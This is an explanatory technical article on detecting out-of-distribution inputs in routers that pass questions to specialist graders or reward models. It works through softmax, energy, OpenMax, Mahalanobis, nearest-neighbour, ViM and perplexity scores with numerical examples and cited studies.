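# Detecting when an input fits none of an evaluator's known domains

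## Why a router with fixed domains misfiles unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. In the closely related task of open-set recognition, a classifier must sort inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from classes absent from its training data. Both fields developed mostly around image classifiers, and both address the same weakness. Developers usually train a classifier as if every later input will come from the same source as the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A classifier built on this assumption doesn't need a way to answer "none of these", and the standard design doesn't provide one.

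Misfiling unfamiliar inputs matters for systems that judge the output of AI models. An evaluator is a model, rule set or person that judges an input or an AI output, for example by scoring it or labelling it unsafe. Developers often divide this work among specialists and use a router to decide which specialist receives each input. The router covers a fixed set of known domains, which are categories for which it has training examples and a specialist exists. A plain router sends even an out-of-domain input, which belongs to none of these categories, to one of the specialists.

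### Three graders and one question

An evaluator might have three specialist graders, for law, finance and healthcare (researchers have built a benchmark of out-of-domain queries around the same three fields). A router reads the user's question and picks a grader, which then reads the question and an AI assistant's answer and returns a score from 0 to 10.

Suppose a user asks how large the penalty term should be when a machine learning classifier keeps violating its constraint on the held-out test cases. The assistant tells the user to try ten values, keep whichever does best on those same test cases, and report that result. This is bad advice, because test cases used to choose the penalty no longer give a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on new data.

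The router has three options, and the words "penalty", "term", "violating" and "cases" look more like law than like the other two, so it sends the question to the law grader. That grader checks for qualities of a good legal answer, such as whether it sets out its conditions and avoids promising an outcome. The answer is orderly and suitably qualified, so the grader returns a 9. This score looks the same as a 9 for good advice about a lease, so anyone who reads it or trains a model on it gets a confident verdict from a grader unfit to judge the question.

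A grader built on a general-purpose language model might have enough machine learning knowledge to catch the mistake, but the design doesn't ensure this, since nobody tested the law grader on such questions or wrote criteria for them.

### Where the confidence comes from

A typical router computes one raw number for each domain, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

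p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + exp(z(3))]

Suppose a question about a lease produces the logits (2.0, 0.1, −0.5) for law, finance and healthcare. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 1.11 and 0.61, so law's share of the total is 7.39 / 9.10, or about 0.81. Now suppose the machine-learning question produces (−6.0, −7.9, −8.5). These logits are all far lower, which could indicate weak evidence for all three domains. Their exponentials are about 0.0025, 0.0004 and 0.0002, but law's share is again about 0.81.

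The second set of logits is the first set with 8 subtracted from each. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, which here are 1.9 and 2.5 in both cases, and discards their overall level. The 0.81 is therefore the probability that the input is law, assuming it belongs to one of the three domains, and the router never computes how likely that assumption is to be true.

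These logits are invented, and a real router may well give high logits to an unfamiliar input. Standard training doesn't prevent this because the usual loss compares the softmax probabilities with the correct label. Adding a constant to all the logits leaves those probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine what the logits' overall level means. Experiments would have to show whether that level still carries useful information.

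### Open space

Computer-vision researchers described the geometry of this problem more than a decade ago. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave open-set recognition its first formal definition. Their illustration is a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds with a flat boundary. Everything on the dog side counts as "dog", including a raccoon and including points arbitrarily far from any dog in the training data, because the boundary only runs where training supplied a rival class. They call the region far from known examples open space. Open-space risk is then the share of the region labelled "dog" that lies in open space:

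R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label "dog" and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains both O and the dogs in the training data. Suppose all the law questions in the training data lie between 0 and 1 on a line. A router that labels everything from 0 to 10 as law has an open-space risk of 9/10, because 9 of those 10 units lie outside the training range. A router that labels only 0 to 1.5 as law has a risk of 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

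Shrinking the region further would lower the risk again, but eventually the router would reject new, ordinary law questions. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define the goal as minimising a weighted sum of open-space risk and error on the training data. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) points out that open-space risk is often hard to quantify because the unknown classes are, by definition, missing from training.

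A router with linear logits has the same geometry, and softmax makes the problem somewhat worse. As an input moves away from the decision boundary into regions far from the training data, the gap between the top two logits usually widens, so the router's confidence rises as inputs become less familiar.

### Routed evaluators in practice

People build real evaluators like the three graders in the toy example. The clearest case is the reward model, which scores an AI system's responses during training as a stand-in for human preferences. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) observes that no single reward model is best at everything. One may lead on mathematics and safety but trail on factual accuracy. Running all of them on every response takes a lot of compute. An earlier method, LASER, picked one reward model for each batch of prompts. Wu and Lu pick one for each preference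 pair, which is a prompt with two candidate responses.

Their router uses a small language model to encode the prompt together with each response. It then scores each of four reward models on its ability to judge this pair, and the highest-scoring model is used to pick the better response. That choice is used directly in training to push the system towards the preferred response. *RLAR* (2026) describes a looser arrangement in which a language-model agent reads the query, the candidate responses and a description of each available reward model, then selects the reward model most likely to judge correctly.

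What happens to such a router on unfamiliar data? Wu and Lu trained theirs on about 50,000 preference pairs and tested it on fresh pairs from one of the same sources, where it led to the right verdict 90.3% of the time. The best single reward model managed 81.4%. On a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, the figures were 87.9% and 87.7%, so nearly all of the advantage had gone. In one category, following precise instructions, the router's 65.6% was slightly below the 66.0% from choosing a reward model at random, and the best single model there reached 70.9%. (Both tests include only pairs that at least one reward model gets right, so a perfect router would have scored 100%.)

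Their remedy is to keep updating the router while the AI system trains. On replayed pairs with known answers, this raised accuracy slightly, from 87.9% to 88.2%. But the feedback comes from the training loss on labels that the chosen reward model supplied, so no independent judge checks the choice. The updated router must still choose one of the four reward models.

There is more evidence on a related problem, choosing which language model should answer a prompt. The decision has the same form, though mistakes probably matter less because most general models have some competence at most things. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on the same 21 datasets and 33 models. The leading methods scored almost alike, even though one of them only clusters similar prompts and trains no neural network. Four leading routers had average accuracies between 70.3%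 and 71.9%, close to the 73.1% of a reference rule that uses hindsight to assign each whole dataset to the model that does best on it. Li and colleagues suggest that much of what routers gain may come from coarse domain structure, such as telling mathematics from code, and rather little from finer judgements about individual prompts.

If a router with fixed domains misfiles unfamiliar inputs, it should do much worse on a domain that was removed from its training data. Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026) tested this in *SeLMRoute* with data from the same benchmark. They left out mathematics, code, logic, knowledge or affective tasks (such as recognising emotions) in turn, trained a router on the rest, and tested it on the missing domain. Their main router fell from 72.6% to 65.7%, and the best of the five versions they tried scored 67.3%. Sending everything to the single best model scores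 69.2%. That comparison is a little unfair to the routers, because the single best model was picked with hindsight, but a router is of little use if it can't beat always choosing the same model.

Their router also shows that describing an unfamiliar input correctly isn't enough to route it well. The router has a model answer questions about each prompt, such as how much mathematical reasoning it needs. Those answers can be accurate for a mathematics problem even if the router's training included no mathematics, but the router would still have no evidence of how each candidate model performs on such problems. Similarly, an evaluator can recognise a question as machine learning without having a grader for it.

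*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) examines where misfiled prompts go. Many routers turn each prompt into a vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then use the nearest training prompts to choose a model. This works well on familiar data, where at least 95% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours come from its own task family. When that family is removed from training, a single other family supplies 78% of the neighbours on one benchmark and 84% on another. The neighbours still look consistent, but the family that supplies the most is rarely the one whose results best predict which model to use. Nearest-neighbour routing then did no better than always choosing the best single model (0.6615 against 0.6618 on the first benchmark, scored as accuracy minus a charge for cost).

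Concentration isn't harmful in itself. When Torti and colleagues replaced the embedding with internal values from a language model, the neighbours on the second benchmark became more concentrated, at 92%, but they came from more useful families and routing improved.

A router doesn't always fail when the subject changes. *LLM Router* (2026) tested six routers on humanities and social-science questions after training them on science and engineering questions, and they lost between 0.4 and 5.7 percentage points compared with training on the full mixture. However, both groups of questions came from the same multiple-choice benchmark, so the topic changed but the task didn't, and the paper explicitly offers no guarantee for radically different queries. Routers seem to handle moderately unfamiliar inputs but fail on more unfamiliar ones, and their stated confidence doesn't show which kind of input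 they have received.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

Inputs can be unfamiliar in several ways that call for different responses. The machine-learning question is out-of-domain because no grader is fit to judge it, and the router should flag it as such.

A router trained on tidy prose may treat a lease question written in text-message slang as very unusual. The question is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it differs from the training data in some respect, but it is still in the law domain, so the law grader is still the right one.

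A question about whether a hospital can deduct a malpractice settlement from its taxes fits at least two domains, law and finance. The router may split its probability between them, and a rule that rejects inputs with a low top probability would then reject the question, even though two competent graders are available. Part of the problem is that the router must choose a single domain. Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select, Not Relearn*, route each token (roughly, a word fragment) among specialist add-ons inside a language model, so different parts of a prompt can in principle go to different specialists.

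Some inputs are familiar but hard. An obscure point of trust law belongs with the law grader, even though that grader may get it wrong. In tests by Li and colleagues, about 12% of the prompts were ones that at most three of the 20 candidate models answered correctly. Two of the leading routers got only 24.6% and 23.2% of these right. The prompts came from datasets the routers had trained on, so a detector of unfamiliar subjects would probably not have flagged them.

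Researchers would call the machine-learning question a semantic shift and the slangy lease question a covariate shift. In a semantic shift, inputs come from classes that training didn't include. In a covariate shift, the style, language or quality of the inputs changes but their category doesn't. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes. For a vision system trained without a bicycle class, a bicycle is a semantic shift. Familiar objects at night are a covariate shift, where the concern is a drop in accuracy.

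Accuracy doesn't always drop on unfamiliar inputs. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, then tested it on reviews of businesses. It was right 94.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% on film reviews, so rejecting the business reviews as unfamiliar would have discarded mostly correct verdicts. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a change in the sources of the text lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points. A detector that reacts to style will therefore sometimes prevent errors and sometimes reject inputs that would have been judged correctly. A router's designer has to decide which shifts should lead to rejection, and semantic shifts matter most for choosing a grader.

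Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the known classes, while far-OOD inputs plainly don't. For the three graders, a question about a sick dog is near healthcare, and a chess puzzle is far from all three domains. In the image benchmark *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in category, but the far-OOD sets also look obviously different. A detector can therefore do well on far-OOD images from style alone, so a good far-OOD score is weak evidence that it would catch an out-of-domain question that shares its vocabulary with law.

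### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each input a novelty score, meant to be higher for less familiar inputs, and reject inputs that score above some threshold. Suppose 20 ordinary law, finance and healthcare questions get scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four machine-learning questions get 12.5, 19.5, 25 and 30.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher novelty score than a random in-distribution (ID) input, meaning one drawn from the same source as the training data. Random scores would give about 50%. Here, the four machine-learning questions score higher than 12, 19, 20 and 20 of the 20 ordinary questions. That is 71 of the 80 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 89%. AUROC involves no threshold, so an operator can't use it to predict how many mistakes a working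 system will make.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Here, 95% of the 20 ordinary questions is 19, so the threshold goes just above 19. One of the four machine-learning questions, the one at 12.5, is wrongly accepted, so FPR95 is 25%.

The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the system flags. FPR95 is measured at the threshold where this rate is 5%, however good or bad the detector is. An FPR95 of 25% means that a quarter of unfamiliar questions reach a grader, not that the system flags a quarter of familiar ones.

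The name FPR95 is easy to misread, and papers also define it in two ways. *OpenOOD* treats familiar inputs as the "positive" class, which gives the definition above. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. With only four machine-learning questions, catching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold has to drop below 12.5. The system then flags eight of the 20 ordinary questions, so the same detector with the same scores now has an FPR95 of 40%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another yet switch between the two definitions without saying so. Anyone comparing published FPR95 figures needs to check whether each one is a share of familiar or unfamiliar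 inputs.

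## Scoring unfamiliarity from a classifier's outputs and internal features

Most detectors leave a trained router unchanged and compute a novelty score from numbers it already produces. The difficulty is choosing the score. Most scores in use were introduced between 2015 and 2022, and newer detectors tend to adjust or combine them.

### Probability, largest logit and energy

The simplest score uses the router's own confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) takes the largest softmax probability and treats a low value as a warning, both of mistakes and of unfamiliar inputs. The maximum-logit score skips the softmax and uses the largest logit directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits, which they call energy after the free energy of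 physics. With the signs arranged so that a higher number means a less familiar input, the three are:

S_prob(x) = 1 − max p(i)

S_max(x) = −max z(i)

S_energy(x) = −T log Σ exp(z(i)/T)

The logarithm is the natural one, and T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. For the lease question from the earlier example, the exponentials of the three logits add up to 9.10, whose logarithm is 2.21, so the energy is −2.21. Each logit of the machine-learning question is 8 lower, so the logarithm is also 8 lower and the energy is 5.79. The question about a hospital's malpractice settlement and its taxes, which fits both law and finance, might get the logits in the last row.

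| Question | Logits (law, finance, healthcare) | Largest probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | (2.0, 0.1, −0.5) | 0.81 | 2.0 | −2.21 |
| Machine learning | (−6.0, −7.9, −8.5) | 0.81 | −6.0 | 5.79 |
| Hospital settlement | (2.0, 1.9, −0.5) | 0.50 | 2.0 | −2.69 |

The largest probability can't separate the lease question from the machine-learning question, while the other two scores separate them by 8. A rule that rejects any question whose largest probability is below 0.6 would also wrongly reject the hospital question and accept the machine-learning question. Energy ranks the hospital question as slightly more familiar than the lease question, because evidence for a second domain adds to the total.

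Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. This is −2.21 + 2.0 = −0.21 for the lease question and 5.79 − 6.0 = −0.21 for the machine-learning question. Unfamiliar inputs tend to have a higher energy and a lower largest logit, so the differences partly or wholly cancel in the sum.

Energy and the largest logit are closely related. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that at T = 1, the log-sum-exp is always larger than the largest logit, by at most log K for K classes. With three domains the gap is at most 1.10, so the two scores can rank two inputs differently only if their largest logits are within about 1.10 of each other. With a thousand classes the gap can reach 6.9.

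Adding a constant to every logit changes these scores but not the training loss, so the scores may not measure anything real. Liu and colleagues argue, however, that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs. If the logits could move freely, a training step would raise the correct one and lower the others by the same total amount. For example, the logits for a law question might move from (0, 0, 0) to (2, −1, −1). Their average is still zero, but the energy falls from −1.10 to −2.09 because spreading the logits out raises the sum of their exponentials. Familiar inputs therefore tend to end up with low energy, but the argument doesn't rule out low energy for unfamiliar inputs.

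Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier that sorts images into ten kinds of object. The classifier assigned a confidence of 1.0 to a familiar photograph and 0.99 to an unfamiliar one of a house number, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, energy detected unfamiliarity better than confidence on average, though its AUROC was slightly lower on two of them.

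New detectors still use energy as a component. *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy. This corrects for classes that receive larger logits than others on ordinary data, whatever the input. If law logits run 3 points higher than the rest, for example, a raw energy score partly measures how much a question sounds like a legal one.

### What each score throws away

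*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) splits the evidence in a logit vector into two parts. The level is the largest logit, max z, and measures how strongly the input matches its best class. The sharpness is the largest logit minus the average logit, max z − mean z, and measures how far that class stands out from the rest. The lease and machine-learning questions both have a sharpness of 1.47, but their levels are 2.0 and −6.0. The hospital question has the same level as the lease question but a sharpness of only 0.87.

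Softmax keeps only the sharpness. To see this, write each logit as the average plus a deviation, z(i) = m + d(i), so that the deviations add up to zero. The factor exp(m/T) then cancels, just as the subtracted 8 did in the earlier example:

p(i) = exp(d(i)/T) / Σ exp(d(j)/T)

That step is exact, and it removes the level completely. If the deviations are small compared with T, then exp(u) is roughly 1 + u. The numerator becomes 1 + d(i)/T and the denominator becomes K, because the deviations sum to zero. The largest probability is then approximately

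1/K + (max z − mean z) / (K T)

which is the sharpness, rescaled. With T = 10, the lease question's largest probability is 0.384 and the approximation gives 0.382.

For energy, the same substitution gives log Σ exp(z(i)) = m + log Σ exp(d(i)). Expanding the exponentials one term further yields approximately

log K + m + Var(z)/2

where Var(z) is the variance of the logits. When the logits are close together, then, energy mostly follows the average logit and is only weakly affected by how they are spread.

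De la Jara and colleagues derived this for models that compare an image with written class names, where each logit is a cosine similarity and the logits hardly differ. An ordinary router's logits can differ by 10 or more, which makes the second approximation inaccurate. For logits of (10, 0, 0), it gives 15.5, but the true log-sum-exp is 10.0, almost exactly the largest logit. In such a router, energy behaves much like the maximum-logit score. The first result, that softmax discards the level, holds for any logits.

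The maximum-logit score has the opposite weakness, because it keeps the level but ignores the other classes. It gives both the lease question and the hospital question 2.0. De la Jara and colleagues found that detecting some unfamiliar images required comparing the classes, while detecting others required the strength of the match. A photograph of a texture matched the known classes strongly overall, but no class stood out. A photograph of a bus clearly matched "truck" best, but the match was unusually weak. In their tests, the best score depended on which set of familiar data was used.

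Their remedy is to keep both parts. They convert the original score, the level and the sharpness to percentiles among familiar inputs, with low percentiles meaning unusual, and take the lowest of the three. An input passes only if all three percentiles clear the threshold. This takes no unfamiliar examples, since they fitted the percentiles on 1,000 unlabelled familiar images and set the threshold on another 1,000. (For images they also add terms that measure level and sharpness in separate regions of the picture.)

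The veto could make a router reject the hospital question for falling in the lowest few percent for sharpness, even though its level is normal. Low sharpness with a normal level is probably better evidence that a question needs two graders than that it needs none, so a router's designer might want to keep the two numbers separate and respond to them differently.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015), was an early attempt to give a neural network an explicit "unknown" answer without retraining it. The method is based on the observation that the whole pattern of logits carries information. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, but an image built to fool the network into answering "hammerhead" may raise that one logit and leave the related ones low.

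For each class, the method first averages the logit vectors of the training examples that the network classified correctly and measures each example's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used the top 20). The fitted curve gives the probability F(d) that an input at distance d from the class average is an outlier. F is near 0 for ordinary distances and approaches 1 for distances larger than almost all those in training.

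For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and shrinks the logits of the top α classes. The class in place i gets the weight

w(i) = 1 − [(α − i)/α] F(d(i))

and its logit becomes w(i) z(i). OpenMax adds up everything it has taken away and makes that the logit of a new class, "unknown". It then applies softmax to the enlarged list and rejects the input if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low. (The formula printed in the paper has the exponential part of the Weibull curve in place of F, which would give distant inputs more weight. The version above follows the paper's description in words.)

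Suppose a question gets the logits (3.0, 1.5, 0.5), so softmax gives law a probability of 0.77. Suppose also that its vector is far enough from the law and finance averages that F is nearly 1 for both. With α = 3, the weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The revised logits are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and "unknown" gets the total amount removed, 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. After softmax, "unknown" has a probability of 0.63, so the router rejects the question.

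The same arithmetic fails on (−6.0, −7.9, −8.5). Shrinking a negative logit moves it towards zero, so law's logit rises from −6.0 to −2.0, while "unknown" receives a total of −6.6. Law's probability therefore rises from 0.81 to 0.95. OpenMax as written needs the top logits to be positive, so anyone applying it to a router should first check that they are. Rejecting directly on F avoids the problem. Bendale and Boult mention this option but consider a fixed cut-off on F hard to calibrate.

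It is also unclear how much OpenMax can gain from a small router. Bendale and Boult's networks had 1,000 classes, so an unfamiliar input could show an unusual pattern across 1,000 logits, while a router with three domains has only three. Even with 1,000 classes, they expected OpenMax to miss an unknown class that closely resembles a known one, such as another kind of shark.

### A separate yes or no for each domain

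Softmax can't represent "none of these" because its probabilities across the known domains must add up to 1. A router can drop that requirement by making a separate yes/no prediction for each domain. It passes each logit through a sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which gives a probability between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other logits. *DOC* (2017) introduced this design for classifying text documents. It rejects a document if every class's probability falls below that class's threshold, and otherwise chooses the class with the highest probability.

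On the lease question, the three sigmoids give 0.88, 0.52 and 0.38, so the router picks law. On the machine-learning question, they give 0.0025, 0.0004 and 0.0002, all below the thresholds of 0.5, so the router returns "none". The hospital question scores 0.88 for law and 0.87 for finance, so a router that allows more than one answer could call both graders.

These calculations borrow logits from a softmax router, and a real system has to train the yes/no classifiers as such. For the law classifier, law questions are the positive examples and all other training questions are the negative ones. The loss for a law question is then

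−log σ(z_law) − log[1 − σ(z_finance)] − log[1 − σ(z_healthcare)]

The yes/no loss for the lease question's logits is 1.35. Subtracting 8 from each logit raises it to 6.00 but leaves the softmax loss at 0.21. Yes/no training therefore gives the overall level of the logits a fixed meaning, at least on familiar questions.

The design lets the router answer "none" but doesn't ensure that it will do so when it should. The law classifier was trained with only finance and healthcare questions as examples of "not law", so its "yes" region can extend far from its training examples, like the dog region that includes the raccoon. A machine-learning question full of legal-sounding words may still get a confident "yes".

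Raising the thresholds shrinks the "yes" regions. *DOC* sets each class's threshold with an outlier rule based on the normal distribution, and *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification* (2018) notes that the thresholds are usually much higher than 0.5. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) found that they significantly improved rejection but could lower accuracy on the known classes.

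Recent language-model routers use the same design. In *Brainstacks* (2026), a small network uses a separate sigmoid to compute a weight for each domain. The system loads a domain's add-on only if its weight is at least 0.12, so it can load several add-ons or none. The training targets come from testing which combinations of add-ons help on a prompt, so a high weight means that the add-on is useful for the prompt, not that the prompt is about that domain.

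*Switchcraft* (2026) routes tool-calling tasks to one of eight language models. It has a sigmoid output for each model's chance of success and a separate output for the case where every model would fail. If that separate output passes a threshold, the router abstains. Otherwise it picks the cheapest model whose chance of success is high enough. During training, before the separate output is ready, the router uses the product of the models' failure probabilities instead. For three models with success chances of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, that product is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but models often fail on the same hard questions, so the true probability would tend to be higher.

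*Switchcraft* predicts competence, which is ultimately what a router needs. But its developers chose the thresholds partly using queries they already knew were impossible for all eight models, so its "none" output has been tuned only on that kind of failure.

### Distances between internal features

A router computes its logits from features, which are the numbers output by the network's second-to-last layer. A text router might have 768 features and three logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so many different feature vectors give the same three logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ViM* that a change in the features can matter for detecting unfamiliar inputs even if it leaves every logit unchanged. Scores based on the features can pick up such changes.

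Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an input's features h lie from the average features μ(k) of each class k. They use the squared Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the fact that some features vary more than others:

D(k) = (h − μ(k))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ(k))

Σ is the covariance matrix shared by all classes. It describes how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The novelty score is the smallest D(k). If the features are uncorrelated, D(k) is the sum over features of (deviation)² / variance.

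Lee and colleagues justify this by relating it to softmax. Suppose the features of each class follow a normal distribution with the shared covariance Σ and the classes are equally common. The probability of class k is then proportional to exp(−D(k)/2). Multiplying out D(k) gives a term hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h that is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, leaving an ordinary softmax with linear logits. Under these assumptions, the Mahalanobis distance keeps the cancelled term, which grows as an input moves away from every class.

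A router might have two features, the first reflecting subject matter and the second reflecting style. The law, finance and healthcare averages are at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (12, 0), and within each domain the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 4. A lease question in text-message slang lands at (0, 6) because its subject is typical of law but its style is not. The machine-learning question lands at (3, 0), halfway between law and finance.

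The slangy lease question is a straight-line distance of 6 from the nearest average, and the machine-learning question is 3 from it, so the lease question wrongly looks less familiar. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, which gives 6²/4 = 9 for the lease question and 3²/1 = 9 for the machine-learning question. This is an improvement, but the two questions still tie.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract a second distance, D(0), measured from the average of all the training data with the covariance of all the training data:

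S_relative(x) = min D(k) − D(0)

If each domain in the example has the same number of questions, the overall average is (6, 0). The overall variance of the style feature is still 4, but that of the subject feature is 25 because the domain averages are spread out along it. D(0) is 36/25 + 36/4 = 10.44 for the slangy lease question and 9/25 = 0.36 for the machine-learning question.

| Question | Position | Straight-line distance | Squared Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
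|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease in slang | (0, 6) | 6 | 9 | −1.44 |
| Machine learning | (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 8.64 |
| Chess puzzle | (0, 20) | 20 | 100 | −1.44 |

The relative score separates the first two questions because the style term appears in both distances and cancels. Ren and colleagues think something similar happens in real networks. In one image test, familiar and unfamiliar inputs differed along only about 120 directions in feature space, and noise from the many other directions hid the difference. Subtracting D(0) removed most of that noise.

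The last row shows a drawback of the relative score, which is that it ignores any feature on which the known domains don't differ. If a chess puzzle happened to match law on the subject feature and was extreme only on the other one, the relative score would treat it exactly like the slangy lease question. The score therefore suits near-OOD inputs better than far-OOD ones. It may also be unnecessary when the model has been fine-tuned on the known domains. On requests to a voice assistant, Ren and colleagues' relative score beat the plain one by 16 points of AUROC with features from a general-purpose language model, but there was almost no difference after they fine-tuned the model on the known request types.

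Both versions rely on the features of each class being roughly normally distributed, which is often not the case. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace much of the method's uneven performance to feature vectors that vary widely in length. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the distances consistently improved results across 44 image models.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do not assume that a domain's examples cluster around their average. They store the features of the training examples, scaled to length 1, and use the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest stored example as the novelty score. Suppose the law training set has ten lease questions close to the point (1, 0) and ten trust-law questions close to (0.5, 0.87). A new question lands halfway between them on the circle of radius 1, at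 (0.87, 0.5). The average of the law questions is about (0.75, 0.43), which is 0.13 from the new question but about 0.5 from every training question. Measured by distance to the average, the new question would seem more typical of law than any of the training questions. With k = 5, its nearest-neighbour score is about 0.52, while an ordinary lease question would score close to 0.

Using the fifth neighbour instead of the first means that one odd or mislabelled training example can't make a region look familiar. The scaling matters a great deal. Without it, FPR95 in one of Sun and colleagues' tests was 61 percentage points worse. Familiar images tended to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, which put familiar images far apart from one another. (This may also be part of the reason energy works, since longer feature vectors usually produce more spread-out logits.)

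Some routers already look up nearest neighbours to choose a model, as in the experiments by Torti and colleagues. Such a router could measure the distance to those neighbours with almost no extra computation.

### Combining features with logits

Wang and colleagues designed virtual-logit matching, or ViM, to use both a classifier's outputs and its internal features. Features of familiar inputs usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. ViM finds the directions of greatest variation in the training data and splits a new feature vector into a part that lies along them and a leftover part, the residual. In two dimensions, if the training examples lie close to a line, the length of the residual is the new vector's distance from that line.

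ViM then turns the length of the residual, r, into a logit for an invented "unfamiliar" class. It multiplies r by a constant α, equal to the average largest logit on the training data divided by the average residual. This puts the new logit on the same scale as the real ones. The novelty score is the softmax probability of the invented class:

S_ViM(x) = exp(αr) / [exp(αr) + Σ exp(z(i))]

Suppose α is 2 and a lease question has the usual logits, (2.0, 0.1, −0.5), and a residual of 0.5. Its virtual logit is 1.0, and its score is 2.72 / (2.72 + 9.10), or 0.23. Any score computed from the logits alone would be the same for a machine-learning question with identical logits. But if that question has a residual of 3, its virtual logit is 6.0 and its score is 0.98.

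Wang and colleagues show that ranking inputs by the ViM score is the same as ranking them by αr plus the energy. ViM is therefore the energy score with a correction for features that the logits don't capture. The residual alone is worse at fine distinctions between similar classes because it contains no information about which class an input resembles. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) still includes ViM in its comparison.

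### Likelihood and perplexity

Another approach is to estimate how probable the input itself is, using a generative model, which learns to produce data like its training data. A language model, for example, gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the likelihood of a text is the product of these probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a likelihood of 1/64.

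Longer texts nearly always have lower likelihoods, so likelihood alone would make any long question look strange. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the n tokens:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ log p(token)]

The perplexity of the four tokens above is 64^(1/4), or about 2.83, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Repeating the same four probabilities would cut the likelihood to 1/4,096 but leave the perplexity at 2.83. To use perplexity as a novelty score, a developer trains a language model on the familiar questions and flags any question with a high perplexity.

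Perplexity depends on wording as well as subject. The slangy lease question may have high perplexity under a model trained on tidy legal prose, while a machine-learning question in plain, common words may have low perplexity. Researchers found a similar problem with densities estimated for images, and Liu and colleagues cite it as a reason for taking their score from a classifier.

The usual fix is to compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. Say a law model gives the slangy lease question an average log-probability of −5.0 per token and the machine-learning question −4.0, so the machine-learning question looks more familiar. If a general model gives them −5.5 and −2.5, the law model's score is 0.5 higher than the general model's for the lease question and 1.5 lower for the machine-learning question. The comparison removes the effect of whatever makes a text improbable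 under any model, such as slang or rare words. Ren and colleagues took the idea for the relative Mahalanobis distance from earlier work of this kind, and they show that it is a likelihood ratio between two normal distributions.

### Data, memory and computation

Every method needs some familiar questions, held back from training, to set its threshold. The other requirements for a router with three domains, 768 features and 50,000 training questions are roughly as follows.

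| Score | Data needed to fit it | Numbers to store | Extra work for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, largest logit, energy | None | None | Negligible |
| OpenMax | Labelled training questions, and some unfamiliar ones for tuning | About 20 | Three short distances |
| Yes/no classifiers | Labelled training questions, and retraining | Three thresholds | Negligible |
| Mahalanobis | Labelled training questions | About 590,000 | Matrix multiplication |
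| Relative Mahalanobis | The same | About 1.2 million | Twice as much |
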